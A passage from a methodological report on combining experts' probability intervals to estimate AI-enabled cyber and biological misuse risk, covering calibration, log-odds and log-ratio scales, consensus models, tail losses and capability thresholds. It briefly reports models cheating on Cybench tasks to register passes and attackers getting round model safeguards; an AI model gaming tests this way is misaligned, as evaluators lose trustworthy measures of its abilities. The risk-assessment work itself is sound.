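| How did an unreleased model score on a benchmark or a simulated company network? | At once, if the developer or evaluator keeps the result back | Judgement of the model's skill |
| What share of past attacks of a certain type got beyond a certain step? | At once, if an investigator has unpublished records | Judgement of attackers without AI |
| How many novices in a trial will finish a laboratory task with a model's help? | Weeks or months | Judgement of uplift |
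| How much cybercrime loss will people report to the FBI for the coming year? | More than a year | Judgement of harm, but not of AI's share in it |
| How many real attacks would succeed with full use of the model? | Possibly never | The judgement the developer wants |

Existing results that the experts haven't seen are the most practical to check intervals against, because nobody has to wait for them. Lorenz and Fritz used hidden benchmark scores to test simulated experts, and a developer could do the same with people before each release. Trials with novices, like Active Site's, are closer to real misuse, but each gives only a few results to check against.

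Ten questions are enough for a rough check of whether an expert's 80% ranges contain the truth 80% of the time or only 50%. If the true rate is 80%, five or fewer of the ten ranges would contain the truth only about 3% of the time. If it is 50%, eight or more would do so about 5% of the time. A shortfall of 12 points, like the one Speirs-Bridge and colleagues found, would take around 45 questions to distinguish from chance.

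Those calculations assume that one miss doesn't make another more likely. Ten questions about the same new model would break that assumption, because a model much stronger than expected would put all ten answers above an expert's ranges. It would be better to draw the questions from several models released at different times, and to include some where AI helped less than people expected.

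## Midpoint and width near the ends of the scale

Even an expert who judges their own ignorance perfectly can't always express it with an interval, because a bounded scale limits how wide the interval can be. On a scale from 0 to 100:

width ≤ 2 × distance from the midpoint to the nearer end

An interval centred on 50 can cover the whole scale, but one centred on 95 can be at most 10 points wide. Extreme ratings therefore tend to look certain, even when the expert is unsure.

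### How lack of room can look like confidence

If panel members knew nothing and picked both ends of every interval at random, intervals with a midpoint of 50 would average 50 points wide, and those with a midpoint of 90 would average only 10. For items rated above 50, a regression would show width falling by one point for each one-point rise in the rating. An analyst could easily conclude, wrongly, that the experts were most certain about the hardest attacks.

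In the earlier example with three raters, C's interval for scenario 3 was half as wide as the one for scenario 1. But it took up half of the 10 points available around its midpoint of 95, while the interval for scenario 1 took up only an eighth of the 80 points available around 60.

Ellerby and colleagues acknowledge in their cyber-security study that an interval centred near the end of the scale can't be wide, and that a linear model can't account for answers that bunch up at the extremes. Standardising the ratings, as they did, doesn't help, because it changes the units but not the shape of the relationship. They planned to try generalised additive models, in which the data determine the shape of each curve. Such a model would fit the narrowing near the ends better than a straight line, but the analyst would still have to decide how much of the narrowing came from the experts' knowledge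 and how much from the lack of room on the scale.

Intervals have less room to be wide near the ends of the scale, which may explain part of their results. Their regression of interval widths did not include the overall difficulty rating, so any attribute that moved this rating towards an end of the scale could have appeared to make experts more certain. But this can't be the whole explanation, because it would have affected widths in the same direction for frequent public reports and available tools, which were both associated with lower difficulty. Instead, the reports were associated with narrower intervals and the tools with wider ones.

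Dividing each width by the largest width possible at its midpoint does not work as a correction for intervals that touch an end of the scale, because the result is always 100%. An expert who answers 0 to 2 would get the same score as one who answers 0 to 100.

### Catastrophic risks are close to zero

The problem is worse for AI risk than for firewalls, because many of the probabilities that matter are very small. Suppose an expert thinks the chance of a particular catastrophe is between 0.01% and 1%. The upper end is a hundred times the lower one, so the expert is very unsure. But on a 20-centimetre slider, this interval covers about 2 millimetres, while an answer of 40% to 60% covers 4 centimetres. A slider that moves in whole percentage points can't record the lower end.

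The usual remedy is to measure probabilities in log-odds:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and ln is the natural logarithm. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, smaller probabilities have negative log-odds, and the scale has no upper or lower limit.

| Answer | Width in percentage points | Ends in log-odds | Width in log-odds |
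|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% to 1% | 0.99 | −9.21 to −4.60 | 4.62 |
| 40% to 60% | 20 | −0.41 to 0.41 | 0.81 |
| 50% to 99% | 49 | 0 to 4.60 | 4.60 |
| 99% to 99.99% | 0.99 | 4.60 to 9.21 | 4.62 |

In log-odds, the expert's range is more than five times as wide as the range from 40% to 60%. Changes in risk are also easier to see. The rise from 0.3% to 1.5% in the Forecasting Research Institute's study of biological risk was 1.2 percentage points, but in log-odds it is as large as a rise from 50% to 83.5%.

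Changing the scale also moves the midpoint. The plain midpoint of 0.01% and 1% is 0.505%, and the log-odds midpoint is about 0.1%. Expected harm depends on the mean probability, which may differ from both. If an expert's belief is spread evenly on a log scale across this range, so that the chance is as likely to be below 0.1% as above it, the mean is about 0.2%. Using the plain midpoint would then overstate expected harm more than twofold, and using the log-odds midpoint would understate it by about half. The log-odds midpoint is better for comparing experts, but an analyst who needs expected harm has to estimate the mean separately.

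### Logarithms for counts and losses

Counts and losses have a lower limit of zero but no natural upper limit, so an ordinary logarithm suits them better than log-odds. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, a loss of between $1 million and $100 million runs from 6 to 8, so its midpoint is 7, or $10 million. The arithmetic midpoint is $50.5 million. The levels of financial loss that Saeri and colleagues used are mostly spaced logarithmically, with several limits a hundred times the previous one.

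A log scale can make people express more uncertainty than they intend, because a curve that looks reasonable on it has a long upper tail when converted back to the original units. In *Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak*, McAndrew, Majumder and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,275 forecasts that 442 people made on Metaculus in 2022. Some questions about the size of the outbreak used a log scale and others a linear one. Forecasts on the log scale tended to score better, especially two or three weeks ahead, but most forecasters had underestimated the outbreak, and the long tails happened to include the true numbers.

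McAndrew and colleagues suspect that forecasters did not always mean to give such wide ranges. The evidence is only suggestive, because forecasters answered different questions on the two scales. A survey on AI misuse could guard against this by converting each answer into ordinary numbers and asking the expert to confirm it: "You have said that losses could be as low as $1 million or as high as $100 million. Is that what you mean?"

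The labels on a scale can matter even more than its shape. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 2%. In a follow-up survey, members of the same group completed the phrase "1 in X" after seeing examples such as a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning. The median was now 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. The survey didn't separate the effect of the new format from that of the examples. Experts with settled views may be less swayed, but a developer shouldn't assume so without testing.

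*Input sought on next steps for the XPT*, a post about the institute's tournament on existential risk, describes people's judgements of tiny probabilities as generally unstable. People often treat such probabilities as zero, but give them too much weight once a question draws attention to them.

Familiar examples that cover the whole length of a log scale could still help experts use it. *The Improbability Scale* proposes scoring a probability p as −log₁₀(p), so 1% scores 2 and 0.01% scores 4. Rolling a seven with two dice scores 0.8, being struck by lightning in a given year 5.4, and winning the Powerball jackpot 8.1. This works well for rare catastrophes but badly for steps that nearly always succeed, since 99% and 99.99% both score almost 0, whereas log-odds separate probabilities near 100% as well as they separate those near 0%.

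### Turning an interval into three parts

Log-odds work for single probabilities, but an interval has two ends, and an analyst usually wants to separate its position from its width. The Interval Consensus Model, which Kloft and colleagues published in 2025, starts by splitting the scale into the parts below, inside and above the interval. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answer 0.80 to 0.90 gives parts of 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10. A log-ratio transformation then turns the three parts into two numbers:

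location = √(1/2) × ln(part below / part above)

transformed width = √(2/3) × ln(part inside / √(part below × part above))

The constants in front only set the units. Location is positive when more of the scale lies below the interval than above it. Transformed width compares the interval's length with the geometric mean of the two outer parts, which is the square root in the formula. This mean is small when one outer part is small, so an interval near an end of the scale has a higher transformed width than an equally long one in the middle.

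| Answer | Below | Inside | Above | Location | Transformed width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 to 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.47 | −0.85 |
| 0.40 to 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | −0.16 | −1.22 |
| One third to two thirds | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.0001 to 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.99 | −6.51 | 0.00 |

A negative width only means that the interval is small compared with the space around it. The first two rows are an example from Kloft and colleagues. Both intervals are 0.10 long, but after the transformation the one near the end of the scale is wider, about as wide as an interval from 0.375 to 0.525. The last row, which isn't from their paper, is the catastrophe with a chance of 0.01% to 1%. After the transformation, it is as wide as an interval covering the middle third of the scale.

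### Answers that touch an end

The formulas fail if any part is zero. Expert B's answer to the ransomware question, 20 to 100, leaves nothing above the interval, so the analyst would have to divide by zero. Kloft and colleagues therefore add a padding constant of 0.01 to each part and divide by 1.03, so the parts again add up to 1. They call the value arbitrary. In their main example, people gave percentages for words such as "often", and slightly different values of the constant hardly changed the results.

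The same padding value of 0.01 is far too large for catastrophic risks, because it is a hundred times the lower end of a range from 0.01% to 1%. With the padding, the transformed width of this range falls from 0.00 to −1.32. The range 40% to 50% gets −1.16, so it once again looks wider than the hundredfold range.

A smaller constant creates a different problem by giving some narrow answers a larger transformed width than broad ones. With padding of one in a million, an answer of 0% to 1% would get a width of 1.88, compared with 1.70 for an answer of 10% to 90%, and this result depends almost entirely on what value the analyst takes "0" to mean.

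*Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* analysed the results of the existential-risk tournament reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). It found that 3% to 6% of the answers to each of four extinction questions were exactly zero, and that most of these zeros came from superforecasters. Some of the forecasters who answered zero may have meant "impossible" and others "too small to bother with". A better survey would offer "below 1 in a million" as its lowest answer, and the analyst could then choose padding to match.

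The transformation can also move an expert's rating. Expert A gave an interval of 55 to 65 and expert B gave 20 to 100, so both intervals have a midpoint of 60. With the standard padding, A's location is 0.31 and B's is 2.15, because B's interval reaches the top of the scale. An expert who confidently answered 95 to 96 would have a location of 2.09, slightly below B's. An analyst who looked only at transformed locations could conclude that B thinks the AI model is very dangerous, when B is mostly uncertain. It would be sensible to report the original intervals too, and to check any conclusion that depends on intervals reaching either end of the scale.

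### Equal evidence, unequal widths

These difficulties stem from a disagreement about what it means to be equally unsure of a common event and a rare one. Suppose researchers watched 100 attempts at each of two attack steps, and 50 attempts succeeded at the first step and five at the second. The table gives rough 95% ranges for the true success rates.

| | 50 of 100 succeeded | 5 of 100 succeeded |
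|---|---|---|
| Range | 40% to 60% | 0.7% to 9.3% |
| Width in percentage points | 20 | 8.6 |
| Width in log-odds | 0.81 | 2.7 |
| Transformed width, without padding | −0.57 | 0.06 |

The researchers have the same amount of evidence about both steps. They seem surer about the rare success when their intervals are measured in percentage points, but less sure when the intervals are measured in log-odds or after the log-ratio transformation. *What are we weighting for?* (2020) explains that as events become rarer, errors in their estimated probabilities generally get smaller in absolute terms but larger relative to the probabilities.

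Other transformations make the two widths nearly equal. Taking the arcsine of the square root of each probability, for example, gives widths of about 0.20 and 0.23. This transformation suits experts whose doubt comes from having seen a limited number of attempts. But log-odds work much better for an expert who doesn't know whether the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000, because that doubt is about the order of magnitude and a few more attempts wouldn't resolve it.

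Kloft and colleagues describe the log-ratio transformation as a pragmatic assumption that may not reflect how people turn a belief into an interval. They chose it after comparing it with one alternative, which did worse when the data came from the other transformation. Anyone who claims that experts are surer about one AI risk than another should check that the order stays the same under at least two transformations.

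### How the model decides whom to trust

Once the answers are in transformed form, the Interval Consensus Model estimates a shared interval for each item. Like an ordinary mixed-effects model, it allows for raters who habitually answer high or low, or wide or narrow. It also allows some raters to be more erratic than others, and some items to be less clear:

location = rater's stretch × (consensus location + error) + rater's shift

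transformed width = consensus width + error + rater's habit

typical size of an error = 1 / (rater's proficiency × item's clarity)

The stretch describes a rater's tendency to push every answer towards the ends of the scale or pull it towards the middle. Proficiency is how closely a rater's answers follow the consensus after the model adjusts for these habits. Each rater has separate proficiency values for location and width, and each item has separate values for clarity ("discernibility" in Kloft and colleagues' terms) on the same two dimensions.

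Suppose two raters judge an item with a clarity of 1. One has a proficiency of 2 and typical errors of about 0.5, and the other has a proficiency of 0.5 and typical errors of about 2. The weight of an answer depends on the square of its typical error, so the first rater's answer counts about 16 times as much. The model estimates all these values together from everyone's answers, without knowing any correct answers, so each rater has to judge several items.

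An analysis of probability words shows why the model can help near the ends of the scale. Kloft and colleagues used answers from 209 people, mainly psychology students, who gave a range of probabilities for each of 16 expressions. For "never" and "always", careless or confused answers can only err towards the middle, so they don't cancel out. The typical interval based on medians moved inwards, while the model's estimates stayed close to 0% and 100%. Estimates of rare AI catastrophes could be pulled inwards in the same way, but an unusually high answer may come from an expert who knows something the others don't, so giving it less weight is harder to justify.

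Kloft and colleagues also tested the model on simulated data, using 16 combinations of 10 to 200 raters and 5 to 40 items, each repeated 500 times. In every combination, the model's estimates of the consensus were closer to the true values than plain means and medians of the transformed answers were. Increasing the number of raters from 10 to 50 roughly halved the error, whereas adding items helped only slightly. Even with ten raters and five items, the correlation between estimated and true values was .92 for both locations and widths.

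Kloft and colleagues simulated the answers using the same model that they then fitted to them, so they expected it to perform best. The simulation shows that the model works when its assumptions hold and that ten raters can be enough to estimate a consensus, but not that real experts behave as the model assumes.

### Raters and items with different spreads

An analyst who has ratings without intervals, or who wants to include predictors such as public tools, could use a location-scale mixed model. An ordinary mixed-effects model assumes that the error has the same variance for every rater and item. A location-scale model has a second equation for this variance:

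ln(error variance) = usual level + effects of predictors + rater's spread effect + item's spread effect

In the example with three raters, the leftover variance was 25. A rater with a spread effect of 0.69 would double that to about 50, because e^0.69 ≈ 2, and an item with an effect of −0.69 would bring it back to 25. In the Interval Consensus Model, a rater's proficiency and an item's clarity likewise combine to determine the size of the errors.

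Brunton-Smith, Sturgis and Leckie (2016), in *Detecting and understanding interviewer effects on survey data*, developed a version of the model for interviewers in a British household survey. Their model lets each interviewer affect both the average and the variance of the answers, and they note that areas could affect the variance too. In an AI misuse panel, experts would replace interviewers and scenarios would replace areas.

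The spread in these models measures how far an expert's midpoints typically fall from the model's predictions, not how wide the expert's intervals are. An expert might always give intervals 10 points wide, while their midpoints typically fall 20 points from the predictions. That expert either draws intervals that are too narrow or knows something that colleagues don't.

Groups of experts can also differ in how much their members disagree. *Assessing inter-rater reliability with heterogeneous variance components models* (Martinková, Bartoš and Brabec, 2022) describes models in which the variance between raters, or between the things they rate, can depend on characteristics such as experience, and applies them to grant reviews. A similar model could test whether virologists disagree with one another more than security experts do.

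Ignoring unequal spread can make results look too certain. In *Assessing the impact of variance heterogeneity and misspecification in mixed-effects location-scale models*, Jeanselme, Palma and Barrett (2025) simulated patients whose measurements varied by different amounts. Ordinary mixed-effects models got the average effect of age right, but their 95% intervals contained the true effect much less than 95% of the time. The models also gave biased estimates of the variation between patients.

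A location-scale model doesn't by itself account for the limited room for spread near the ends of the scale. Ratings that average 50 can have a standard deviation of up to 50, compared with about 17 for ratings that average 97. In the model's estimates, this limit could look like agreement among experts. Jeanselme and colleagues found that errors in the equation for the average bias the estimates of spread, while errors in the equation for spread leave the average effects unbiased. An analyst should therefore choose a suitable scale and get the equation for the average right before interpreting differences in spread.

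### Proficient raters can still be wrong

All these models estimate raters' reliability by comparing them with one another. On the panel that misjudged when AI would match the virologists, anyone who regularly gave much earlier dates than the others would have looked unreliable, so a consensus model could have given less weight to the people who were right.

The Interval Consensus Model also assumes that each item has one consensus. For the two discussion groups that disagreed in SaferAI's workshop, it would estimate a single interval and might rate the smaller group as less proficient. Kloft and colleagues note that related models allow for several groups with different views. For future work, they also suggest asking for a best guess along with the two ends of the interval, which would add a third dimension to the model.

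Small panels make it hard to tell who is proficient. In the simulations with ten raters, the correlation between estimated and true proficiency for location was .71 with 20 items and .80 with 40. With ten raters and ten items, the correlation for the clarity of an item's location was .70. Kloft and colleagues recommend more than 20 items for studying the raters themselves. SaferAI's experts gave 50 estimates each, but these covered only ten factors, so they were probably less informative than 50 separate items. If the model can't distinguish the raters, it gives them roughly equal weights, which is reasonable but not much better than a plain average of the transformed answers.

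The CESG ratings would be a good test. They include 38 experts and 25 components, well within the range of the simulations, and some of the intervals presumably touch an end of the scale. Asking a new panel on AI misuse about hidden benchmark results would show whether the raters with high estimated proficiency also come closest to the true scores.

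## Sources of uncertainty in AI risk that experts' intervals can miss

An expert can give a well-calibrated range on a suitable scale and still leave out most of the uncertainty about harm from AI, because the range covers only what the expert was asked about. Questions are usually about average losses, today's AI and one type of attack, so a developer learns little from the answers about rare disasters, next year's AI or other attacks. Rewording the question often helps more than asking for wider ranges.

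### Rare disasters

Suppose 999 of every 1,000 successful attacks of a certain kind cost $200,000 each, and the other one spreads to thousands of firms and costs $1 billion. The average cost is:

0.999 × $200,000 + 0.001 × $1 billion ≈ $1.2 million

One in a thousand of these attacks accounts for more than 80% of their average cost of $1.2 million. An expert who has investigated 500 of the attacks has a 61% chance of never having seen one of the costly ones (0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61). If an expert who has seen none of them puts the average between $150,000 and $300,000, the range fits everything they have seen, but the true average is four times its upper end.

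Murray and colleagues think the damage per cyber attack is probably fat-tailed, meaning that extreme losses are rare but still make up much of the total. They asked experts for their uncertainty about the average damage per attack, and acknowledge that people find it hard to judge extreme losses intuitively.

Even a correct average may not show how large a loss could be. Two threats could each have an expected loss of $1 billion a year if one costs about that much every year and the other has a 0.5% chance each year of costing $200 billion. An expert could give the same range for both averages, but only the second threat could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, which OpenAI includes in its definition of severe harm.

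Murray and colleagues suggest modelling the tail separately, and note that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that harm exceeds a certain amount. An analyst could therefore ask an expert for the chance that attacks of a given type will cost more than $1 billion, $10 billion and $100 billion next year. Suppose the expert answers 5%, 1% and 0.2%. Each tenfold increase in the loss cuts the chance only fivefold, so if the pattern is smooth, losses of $10 billion to $100 billion contribute twice as much to expected harm as losses of $1 billion to $10 billion. The analyst should also ask where the pattern stops, as it eventually must, because the largest losses may account for most of the expected harm.

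### Ratings of "current AI" expire

In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. An expert asked that month might reasonably have given current AI a 0% to 10% chance of breaking into a much more secure network unaided. By December, two models had done this in every completed run on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest network. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI had expected Zero Energy to remain unbeaten "for a lot longer".

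An expert's range for "current AI" may be right in April but may no longer apply in December, when the term refers to a different model. Widening the range would be a poor remedy, because it would mix doubt about today's models with doubt about the pace of progress.

SaferAI avoided this problem by tying each estimate to the hardest benchmark task that a model can reliably solve. But someone still has to decide which level a real model has reached, and models don't solve tasks in order of difficulty. In October 2025, the best BountyBench result that Murray and colleagues knew of came from a system that had solved five tasks. They had ranked these 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty out of 47. They added the ranks, which gave 113, and then added up the ranks from the easiest task until the next one would have exceeded that total:

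1 + 2 + … + 14 = 105

They therefore put the system at level 14. The ratings for that level are for a model that can solve all of the 14 easiest tasks, but the system had solved two of those and three much harder ones.

A scale of this kind also gives the same top rating to every model that reliably solves its hardest task, however much their abilities differ. An analyst should therefore include at least one level well beyond existing models and describe it by what an attacker could do with a model at that level.

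Each rating also needs a date, because attackers and defenders change their methods. Murray and colleagues give the example of Cl0p, a ransomware group that used to steal and encrypt its victims' data but now increasingly only steals it. An estimate of how often such a group succeeds at encryption loses relevance even if AI does not change. A better version of the ransomware question would be: "Assume a model that breaks into a network like Zero Energy in nine of ten attempts. How many of 100 attacks by this group would succeed against firms defended as they were in December 2026?"

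Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe generally agreed that updates should happen when new evidence appears, as well as on a fixed schedule. Triggers would include the release of a much more capable model or a new kind of attack. Jackson and colleagues also propose recording the assumptions behind each number, with the evidence for them, so that someone notices when an assumption stops being true.

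### Attacks and defences left out of the risk model

SaferAI favoured cyber scenarios that had often happened before and removed those it considered unrealistic, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure. But AI could make those attacks possible. Multiplying past figures can't capture this risk, because a hundredfold increase from zero attacks is still zero. Murray and colleagues recognise the problem, using the example of amateurs who target the control systems of a uranium-processing plant. They concede that choosing absolute numbers for a new threat is a different task from estimating uplift for an existing one. Their method also can't cover attacks that nobody has thought of.

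Workshop participants warned that many current methods may in effect produce lower bounds on risk. According to Jackson and colleagues, a lower bound can still be useful for comparing safeguards, but is less suitable for setting a threshold, where a developer needs to know how bad things could get. An analyst could account for some of the missing risk by asking experts what share of all harm would come from kinds of attack outside the listed scenarios. Suppose the listed scenarios add up to between $10 billion and $20 billion a year, and an expert thinks unlisted attacks would cause 20% to 70% of all harm. The total is then between $12.5 billion (10 / 0.8) and about $67 billion (20 / 0.3) a year. Experts will probably be bad at estimating that share, but leaving out the question amounts to assuming the share is zero.

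Murray and colleagues also left out how defenders would react, because they expected attackers to adopt AI faster. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports a similar view from Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), who warned that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. His warning supports the assumption that attackers will adopt AI faster, but doesn't show how much faster. One expert answering the ransomware question may assume that the firm changes nothing, while another may assume that it buys AI tools that find its flaws before attackers do. Asking for two ranges would be better, one with today's defences and one after defenders have had the same AI for a year. Jackson and colleagues note that a risk model could represent such reactions directly, but that this would greatly increase the number of values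 to estimate.

Experts' intervals for separate quantities can also miss the correlations between them. A model with n quantities has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so five quantities have 10 possible correlations and the ten in SaferAI's ransomware model have 45. Most current risk models treat the quantities as independent. Jackson and colleagues think this is rarely justified, since an AI model that is good at creating malware is probably also good at evading detection. Asking about all 45 pairs at five capability levels would add 225 questions for each expert. Jackson and colleagues see this as a reason to use fewer quantities, and warn that the correlations may be so uncertain that modelling them defeats the purpose. One extra question might capture much of the effect: "If AI turned out to help more than you expected with getting in, how would you change your estimates for the other steps?"

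### Test results that mislead everyone at once

Suppose nine experts read that a model solved 20% of the tasks in a test, and each estimates that 25 to 40 of 100 attacks would succeed. If the reported score had been 60%, each would have estimated 50 to 70. If the correct score was 60%, but the testers gave the model too little time, all nine midpoints would be 27.5 points too low. The experts' agreement would not reveal this error, because their ranges cover only their uncertainty about what a score of 20% implies, not whether the score is right.

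Published scores can easily understate what the best AI can do. When Murray and colleagues looked up Cybench results in 2025, the official leaderboard still showed a best score of 22.5%, so they used the 55% that Anthropic had reported for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 37 of the tasks. They had no newer results for BountyBench and thought they had probably underestimated the best AI of the time. The software built around a model can also greatly affect its score. In *Antiproof* (2026), a system designed to find software flaws detected 44 of 46 BountyBench vulnerabilities. The highest previously reported rate its developers knew of was 20%.

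Benchmark scores can also be too high. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) covers 23 Cybench tasks, and on five of them every pass under the baseline instructions came from cheating. One of the five, Partial Tenacity, had ten such passes. SaferAI had used this task to define a capability level for its human experts.

Records of past attacks are also incomplete. Attackers publish little, and mostly about their successes, and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations. SaferAI gave all its experts the same baseline figures, so any error in those figures could have affected every estimate.

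An analyst should tell experts how the testers ran the test, including the number of attempts, the budget and whether safeguards were on. The analyst can then ask for one rating assuming the score is right, another assuming it is far too low, and the chance of each. If an expert's best guesses are 33 and 60 and the chance that the score is far too low is 25%, the weighted average is 0.75 × 33 + 0.25 × 60 ≈ 40. The expert's overall range should then extend well above 40, unlike the range based on the score alone.

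### Experts who have read the same reports

Adding experts improves an average only to the extent that their errors differ. If each expert's error is typically σ and any two experts' errors have a correlation of ρ, the standard error of the average of n experts is:

standard error = σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

With no correlation this reduces to the familiar σ / √n. The table uses an invented error of 20 points.

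| Number of experts | Standard error, independent errors | Standard error, correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 9 | 6.7 | 12.3 |
| 36 | 3.3 | 11.3 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 11.1 |

With a correlation of 0.3, expanding a panel from nine to 36 experts reduces the standard error by only one point, and no panel can reduce it below about 11 points.

Neither the experts' answers nor a mixed-effects model can show that the experts' errors are correlated. If one alarming report leads every expert to rate a scenario 15 points too high, the model will count those 15 points as an item effect, as though the scenario really were more dangerous.

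There are good reasons to expect experts to make the same mistakes, as the biological-risk panel did in forecasting when AI would match virologists. Jackson and colleagues point out that experts struggle to give informed answers without test results or incident data. Panels also draw on a small group of specialists, who have presumably read much of the same material.

The workshop considered two other sources of estimates. Forecasters with good track records might partly replace specialists, but it is unclear whether they can judge how much a given capability helps with a specific step of an attack. AI models that simulate experts are cheap, but their answers reflect their training data, and Jackson and colleagues consider it circular to use AI models to estimate the risks of similar models. They worry that this circularity could bias the estimates more as models become more capable, and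 that policymakers may not trust the results.

Organisers could easily ask each expert which evidence affected their rating most, and what they would have answered without it. They could also give an important test report to only half of the panel before the first round. If those who read it rate a scenario at 70 on average and the others at 50, the 20-point difference is an estimate of the report's effect. Recruiting people with separate evidence would also help, such as investigators who respond to attacks and insurers who cover the losses.

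### Checking the 2025 estimates against 2026

The standard way to validate a risk model is to compare its predictions with what happened. Jackson and colleagues explain that this isn't possible for AI catastrophes, which haven't occurred and which the risk models are meant to help prevent. They suggest checking how much the result changes when uncertain inputs change, and whether the most important factors stay the same when different people supply the estimates. Passing these checks shows that a risk model is stable, but it could still be wrong. Comparing individual estimates with the results of uplift studies is more informative.

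A first check on SaferAI's estimates is whether AI has reached the capability levels they assume. The table shows the levels SaferAI used with simulated experts alongside more recent results. The human experts considered the same top tasks.

| | Cybench | BountyBench |
|---|---|---|
| Level of the best AI in October 2025 | Labyrinth Linguist, 19th of 42 tasks in difficulty | Paddle, 14th of 47 |
| Top level | Randsubware, 38th of 42 | PyTorch Lightning, 47th of 47 |
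| Results in 2026 | More than 80% of a set of 33 tasks, with three attempts at each | 44 of 46 vulnerabilities detected |

*CT0* (2026) reports that the record Cybench score rose from under 20% to above 80% in two years, so scores for whole tasks no longer separate the strongest models. But SaferAI's levels require a model to solve the task more than 90% of the time. A model that succeeds in only 42% of single attempts will succeed at least once in three attempts about 80% of the time (1 − 0.58³ ≈ 0.80). *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (2026) reports a stricter test from May, with controls against cheating. None of the agent setups tested solved Randsubware or 15 other tasks out of 33, and those 16 included all four of the hardest Cybench tasks that SaferAI had selected.

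BountyBench is closer to saturated, although the PyTorch Lightning flaw could be one of the two that Antiproof missed. Antiproof's developers counted a success whenever it reported the right flaw, and some models may have seen these flaws in training. Memorization probably isn't the main reason for its high score, because Antiproof found 64 of 66 when the developers added flaws that became public in 2025 and 2026.

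By mid-2026, AI had nearly reached SaferAI's top level on BountyBench but had not clearly reached it on Cybench. These results don't include GPT-6.2 Astra, which may well have reached it on both. This would be easy to check, since 30 successes in 30 attempts at a task would show with 95% confidence that a model succeeds more than 90% of the time.

The Zero Energy result helps check whether the estimates for that level were right, but only for some steps of an attack. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 attempts, and that the quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. Twelve successes out of 12 suggest a true success rate above 78% on that network. In SaferAI's discussion, some experts had doubted that AI would be better than people at moving from machine to machine inside a network, while others thought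 automating hours of difficult reasoning would help a lot. The result favours the second view. But no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start, so the result can't confirm an estimate for a complete attack on a firm that defends itself.

Evidence about the number of attacks is vaguer. SaferAI's experts thought AI could save attackers most of their technical work, but disagreed about whether groups would then attack more often and risk drawing attention. Some also argued that the main obstacle for new ransomware groups was trust rather than skill, since the LockBit gang had asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. In November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and many used cheap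 open models or illegally resold access to other models. This supports the experts who expected more attempts, as well as SaferAI's assumption that attackers can get round safeguards. But "a marked rise" is consistent with both a prediction of 50% more attempts and a prediction of five times as many.

### Why AI's share of attacks is hard to measure

Even exact counts of attacks wouldn't show how many were due to AI. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, found no source that attributed a measurable share of intrusions to AI agents. They counted 89,749 newly published software vulnerabilities from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025, but attacks did not come noticeably sooner after disclosure. For flaws that the US cyber-security agency CISA listed as exploited within 90 days, the median time from publication to listing was between two and five days in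 every year from 2022 to 2026. The paper's figures for 2026 cover only flaws published by mid-July, so they largely predate the rise that the NCSC reported.

Lbath and colleagues think defenders may have coped with the extra flaws, or attackers may not yet have been using AI widely. The records can't show which explanation is right. If AI doubled the number of attempted attacks while defenders' AI halved the success rate, the number of successful attacks would stay the same even though AI had changed both.

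Lbath and colleagues cite figures from the security firm Mandiant showing that the average time from a fix to the first observed attack fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023, before language models were finding flaws in real software. An analyst who compared only 2018 with 2026 would therefore give AI credit for a change that had mostly happened without it.

Jackson and colleagues add that vulnerability databases typically don't record AI's contribution, even when other sources confirm it. As attackers come to use AI routinely, there will also be fewer attacks made without AI to compare them with. Jackson and colleagues conclude that trials with recruited participants may become the only reliable way to estimate uplift.

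In the meantime, an analyst can ask experts about something investigators will be able to see, such as "In what share of the ransomware cases your firm investigates in 2027 will it find from the logs that an AI agent chose and ran the commands?" The answer wouldn't measure uplift, because some of those attacks would have succeeded without AI, but experts would find out within about a year whether their ranges contained the actual share.

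## How intervals are combined and what they change at a threshold

A developer has to pool the experts' ranges into one result and compare it with a capability threshold. Recording the width of the ranges is worthwhile only if the comparison sometimes comes out differently than it would with single numbers. Whether it does depends on the pooling method and the rule the developer applies at the threshold.

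### Two experts with no common ground

Suppose a developer adds safeguards whenever there is at least a 20% chance that a new model gives attackers an unacceptable amount of uplift. One expert puts the chance at 1% to 5% and another at 40% to 60%. Each range covers the values where the expert thinks the estimate could settle after thorough testing. The developer could pool the two answers in at least three ways:

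| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average the ends | (1 + 40) / 2 and (5 + 60) / 2 | 20.5% to 32.5% |
| Take the outer envelope | Lowest lower end and highest upper end | 1% to 60% |
| Mix distributions | Half the probability spread over each range | Half on 1% to 5%, half on 40% to 60% |

One of the two experts is sure that the model doesn't need safeguards, and neither thinks any value between 20.5% and 32.5% is possible. But the averaged range lies entirely above 20%, so the developer would conclude that the panel was sure the model needs safeguards.

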